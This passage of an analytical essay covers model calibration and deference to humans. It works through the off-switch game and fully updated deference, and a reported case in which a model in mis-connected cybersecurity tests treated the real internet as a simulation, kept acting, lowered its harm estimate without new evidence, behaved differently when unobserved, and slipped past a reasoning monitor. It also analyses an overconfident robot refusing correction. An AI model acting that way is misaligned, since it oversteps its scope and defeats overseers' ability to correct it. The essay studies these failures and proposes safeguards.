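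The experiment gave seven models 31 unanswerable questions and 14 with definite answers. When the models answered directly, they correctly chose "cannot be determined" on 77.1% of the unanswerable questions. When they could reason at any length, this fell to 62.1%. Instructions to reason lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by less than two points. The effect was clear in three Qwen models, inconclusive in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reversed in the smallest model. None of the seven was trained specifically for long reasoning, and Bogdan did not measure how uncertain they were about their own precision. The experiment therefore supports the claim that further reasoning can make a model less likely to abstain, but it is weaker evidence for this theory's explanation of why.

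### What an outside check adds

Even an internal signal that correctly detects a problem may not predict whether the answer is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put errors into chains of arithmetic and trained probes on the models' internal activity. The probes detected the corrupted text almost perfectly, but their output did not predict whether the final answer was right. Using the probes to trigger a second attempt gave mixed results, and some methods made right answers wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones.

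A check is useful only if it gives different results for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions that involve a common misconception. If it reviews its own answers and approves 99% of the right ones and 97% of the wrong ones, its approval raises the probability that an answer is right only from 60% to 60.5%. Because its mistakes have different causes, an outside source might approve 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Its approval would then raise the probability to 87%, and its disagreement would lower it to 16%.

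Changing the context can provide a little of this independence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it improved calibration by up to 26%, with no further training. This removes a bias towards the model's own answer, but the model still judges the answer with the same knowledge.

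### Uncertainty about what people want

A system can also be wrong about what its users value. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. The person knows *U* and allows the action only if *U* is positive.

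If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is the mean of *U*. If it defers, it keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0, so the expected value is the mean of max(*U*, 0). Deferring to a perfectly rational person therefore never does worse than acting immediately, and it does better whenever *U* could be positive or negative.

Suppose the robot's belief about *U* is Gaussian with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected value of deferring is then

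*m* Φ(*m*/*σ*) + *σ* φ(*m*/*σ*),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, this is 0.691 + 0.704 = 1.396. Acting immediately is worth 1, so deferring gains about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the gain is only about 0.004.

People make mistakes, which can erase a small gain from deferring. The last column of the table shows how often the person can make the wrong choice at random before deferring is no better than acting alone.

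| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Precision | Gain from deferring | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic person, who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. The gain is then

*σ*² × *s* − |*m*| × *c*,

where *s* is how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value, averaged over the robot's belief, and *c* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As the variance shrinks, only the second term remains, and the robot sees every correction as a loss. This can be the right conclusion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

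### When confidence removes the reason to defer

The robot decides whether to defer using its own estimate of the standard deviation, which may be wrong. Suppose it believes the standard deviation is 0.5, but the true values of actions like this one have a standard deviation of 2. It expects to gain only 0.004 from deferring to a person who never errs, so if the person makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, it acts alone and loses an average of 0.38 compared with deferring. A robot that becomes overconfident as it learns will stop accepting correction, just like one whose confidence is justified. A version of this objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

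One reply is that a well-informed robot should need less correction, which is true but assumes the robot is well informed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and they conclude that designers need to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately. The robot's safety then depends on its calibration, which brings back the fifth premise.

Designers could instead make the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper leaves open whether designers can find priors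 that naturally favour deferring.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The game gives an uncertain system a good reason to defer, but it does not protect against a system that is wrongly certain.

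### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

Misjudged reliability can do more damage when a model works alone for a long time. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that the stakes are especially high for agents, because one badly calibrated decision can affect everything that follows.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which this seems to have happened. The prompts described a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the real internet. The most detailed evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which explained away many signs that its surroundings were real. When it found a large number of real web domains, for example, it described them as part of a very elaborate simulation.

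Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence, without the preceding context, to separate instances of the same model, which judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. But during the test, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of cases. It had treated the evidence as simulated in 72% and had not addressed the question in 27%.

Questioning the model did not help much either. When researchers replayed one moment and asked for the probability that the target was real, the model's estimate was 5%. When they then asked why it was continuing despite a 5% chance of harm, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence.

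One interpretation is that the model gave too much weight to a prior, which is also how some researchers explain hallucinations. The prompt led the model to strongly expect a simulation, and the model interpreted each new observation in light of that expectation. But enough contrary evidence should overcome even a strong prior. If the odds in favour of a simulation began at 1,000 to 1, and each observation was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, ten independent observations would make the odds about even. This evidence can't accumulate if the model treats every observation as simulated because it already believes it is in a simulation.

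A perfect copy of the internet would produce the same observations as the real one, so those observations would not be evidence against its being a copy. The model would instead have to rely on how plausible it was that anyone had built such a copy for a test.

Anthropic calls the behaviour biased reasoning and does not describe it in terms of precision. Some of its findings are also hard to explain as a simple mistake about the evidence. At one point in the replays, adding signs of reality raised the share of responses that mentioned the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model's actions hardly changed. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably changed what it did. The model also acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that the operators would not read its answer. Its stated belief may therefore not have guided its actions.

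### Remedies that do not rely on the model's confidence

If a model's confidence can fail in this way, the decision to defer needs some other basis. The table compares the options for the earlier system, which was 95% confident on every question but got 10 of 900 ordinary questions wrong and 40 of the 100 that involved a misconception. As before, a mistake counts as a loss of 1, and asking a helper who is right 90% of the time counts as a loss of 0.1.

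| When the system defers | Total cost |
|---|---|
| When its own confidence is below 0.8 | 50 |
| On the topic where past records show many mistakes | 30 |
| On that same topic, after the misconception has moved to another | 69 |
| When a second model disagrees, if that model repeats 30 of the 40 misconception mistakes | 42 |
| On every question | 200 |

As in learning to defer, outside data on past answers gives the best result here. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained one language model on the past answers of eight others to predict whether a new answer would be right. But if the misconception moves to a topic with no records, deferring on the old topic costs more than never deferring. (The figure of 69 assumes that the old topic has become as easy as the ordinary questions.)

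*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a calibration method after a change of language. Calibration still reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities to 0.08, but the change removed the method's mathematical guarantee. Another version of the method did worse than the raw probabilities when it was moved from one kind of mathematics problem to another. Developers therefore need to keep collecting new records and to check some confident answers at random, because they will never find new confident mistakes if they check only the doubtful answers.

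An ensemble compares the answers of several networks, so it needs no record of past mistakes, but it works only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes. Johnson and colleagues showed that an ensemble can agree confidently on a wrong solution when all its members share the same faulty assumptions. Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its monitors, which checked models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Separate instances that saw the evidence without that reasoning did much better, even though they were copies of the same model. Withholding the first model's argument from a reviewer may matter as much as using a different model for the review.

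A fixed rule requires a model to defer in certain situations, however confident it is. In the example, deferring on every question would be wasteful and would double the mistakes from 50 to 100, because the helper is less accurate overall. Fixed rules make more sense for a narrow class of actions that would be very harmful or hard to reverse, provided that whoever makes the decision is competent to judge them. For instance, a model could be required to get permission before contacting any system that its task does not name, so that it would not have to work out whether the system was real.

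Putting such a rule in the prompt may not be enough. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 test with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. Cutting off network access works whatever the model believes, whereas a written rule is one more input that the model can underweight. Anthropic thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.
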